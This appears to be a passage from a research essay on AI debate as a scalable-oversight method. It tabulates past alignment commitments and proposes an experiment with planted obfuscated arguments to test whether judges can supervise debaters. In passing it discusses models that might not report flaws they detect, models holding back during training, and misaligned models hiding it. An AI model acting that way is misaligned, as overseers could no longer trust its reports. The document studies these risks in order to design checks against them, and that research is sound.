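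Yudkowsky's argument that people can't check a plan that depends on knowledge they lack also implies that judges should do worse as the debaters' lead over them grows. If judges stayed accurate as the lead widened, that would count against his view, at least over the range tested. Wentworth's position is harder to test because it requires only that one vital property exists that people can't check, and that claim is about as hard to refute as the claim that some protocol will work. A critic who shares his view could make it testable by naming the property before the experiment.

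| Date | Commitment | Specific enough to fail? | Outcome so far | Threshold, date or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues: test whether honesty beats any liar | Yes | Not met | None |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues: the judge's view should settle by the end | Too vague without a figure | A possible warning sign in 2026 | None |
| 2020 | Barnes and colleagues: judges right more than 90% of the time | Yes | Not met, but no figure published | Threshold |
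| March 2023 | Anthropic: failed techniques would indicate a pessimistic scenario | Too vague | Cannot be judged | Consequence: sound the alarm |
| July 2023 | Leike: milestones in 2025 and 2026, solution by mid-2027 | Yes | First apparently missed; last not yet due | Dates, and a public admission |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's weak-to-strong team: progress in three areas | Too vague | Cannot be judged | None |
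| Early 2024 | Hubinger: odds for three risks | Yes, as probabilities | One lowered, two without new figures | None |
| 2025 | *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*: proof that the protocol works | Yes | Met for stable arguments | None |
| 2025 | *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*: error rate below ε | Not until ε has a value | Untested | None |
| 2025 | Hubinger: misaligned models will hide it better | Yes, but open-ended | Unsettled | None |

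### A test that both sides could accept

A fair test would run a trained protocol on arguments already known to be obfuscated. It could use physics and engineering questions that can be answered either by a short method, such as applying a conservation law, or by a calculation too long for the debaters to check in full. The experimenters would put errors in some of the calculations so that they reached a false conclusion.

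Leike told Filan about a similar method, in which researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and measure how often a supervisor finds it. They also compare how often a model can tell that an answer is flawed with how often its written critique mentions the flaw. He said a large difference would be very worrying, because the model might not be reporting flaws it can detect. But an obfuscated argument creates the same difference even if the model is honest, since the model can detect that something is wrong but can't locate the flaw. The test can use this difference to select obfuscated arguments. An argument would qualify only if the debaters rejected its conclusion at least 95% of the time but found the planted flaw no more often than by guessing.

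The test would have four groups of 200 arguments:

| Group | How the experimenters make it | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| False and fragile | Corrupt one step in a long chain | Obfuscated arguments still win |
| True and fragile | Leave a similar chain intact | The protocol can't supervise work that rests on such chains |
| False and stable | Corrupt enough of the independent evidence to reverse the conclusion | Training has not produced a competent opponent |
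| True and stable | Leave the independent evidence intact | The protocol is less useful in practice than in theory |

Both debaters would start as copies of one model, and training would reward them for winning, even when they defended a false answer. They would take turns speaking first. Before the real test, the experimenters would have to confirm on ordinary questions that training had worked, because otherwise a failure would be as uninformative as Guan and Hou's. They would then continue training only the dishonest debater. If it kept finding new ways to win, it had not been using its strongest strategies, and the test would have to be postponed. This adapts a check that Buhl's team suggested for models that hold back during training.

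The judges would know school-level physics, have practice in judging debates and get an hour for each debate. They should do no better than chance when they answer these questions on their own. They could judge an argument "true", "false" or "undecided". On a false argument, "undecided" would count as correct, because the judge has not accepted the lie. On a true argument, it would count as a mistake, so that judges couldn't pass by rejecting everything.

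A protocol would pass if there were fewer than 20 mistakes in each group, which matches the standard of more than 90% correct that OpenAI's team set in 2020. If mistakes are independent, a protocol that is 95% reliable would fail a given group about once in 375 attempts, and one that is 85% reliable would pass about once in 70. The 800 debates would take ten judges two full working weeks. Testing for Barnes's "very high reliability" would require a stricter pass mark and more debates, but a protocol that failed this test would not meet her standard.

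Before the test, the protocol's designers and critics would publish their expectations, including how likely they thought it was to pass if alignment is hard and how likely if alignment is tractable. If the protocol failed on any of the four groups, its designers would withdraw their claim about arguments of that kind, and developers would not rely on it for such arguments in a safety case until a new version had passed on fresh questions. If it passed on all four, critics would lower their estimate of the probability that alignment is hard by the amount their published figures implied.

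Under current theory, the newer protocols with well-trained debaters should pass every group except the true and fragile one, where they are designed to withhold an answer. A pass there would be surprising and would suggest that the protocol can use the debaters' knowledge of where a flaw could be.

### What failure would leave standing

A failure would refute the claim for that protocol, with similar judges and questions. It would not refute the wider agenda, and it would not be evidence about weak-to-strong training, which doesn't depend on arguments. It also would not show how often obfuscated arguments arise on their own, because the experimenters planted them.

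In a second stage, the debaters could write their own arguments, and the experimenters could count the debates that the honest side lost despite knowing the right answer, because it could not find the flaw in its opponent's argument. If this happened in only a few debates out of thousands, failure on the planted arguments would be less alarming for present models, though a more capable model might still learn to produce such arguments deliberately.

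An impossibility theorem can rule out many protocols at once, which no experiment can do. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved in October 2026 covers every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. But it doesn't show how many of the decisions that developers want to supervise rest on fragile arguments. If a survey found that most of them do, the survey and the theorem together would be strong evidence against using any debate of this type to supervise those decisions.

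To refute the whole agenda, a theorem would also have to cover methods that involve no debate and protocols that use information about how people judge. Even then, it might describe only the worst case. Many problems that are intractable in general have instances that people solve every day, so researchers would still have to find out whether a developer is likely to face the hard ones.
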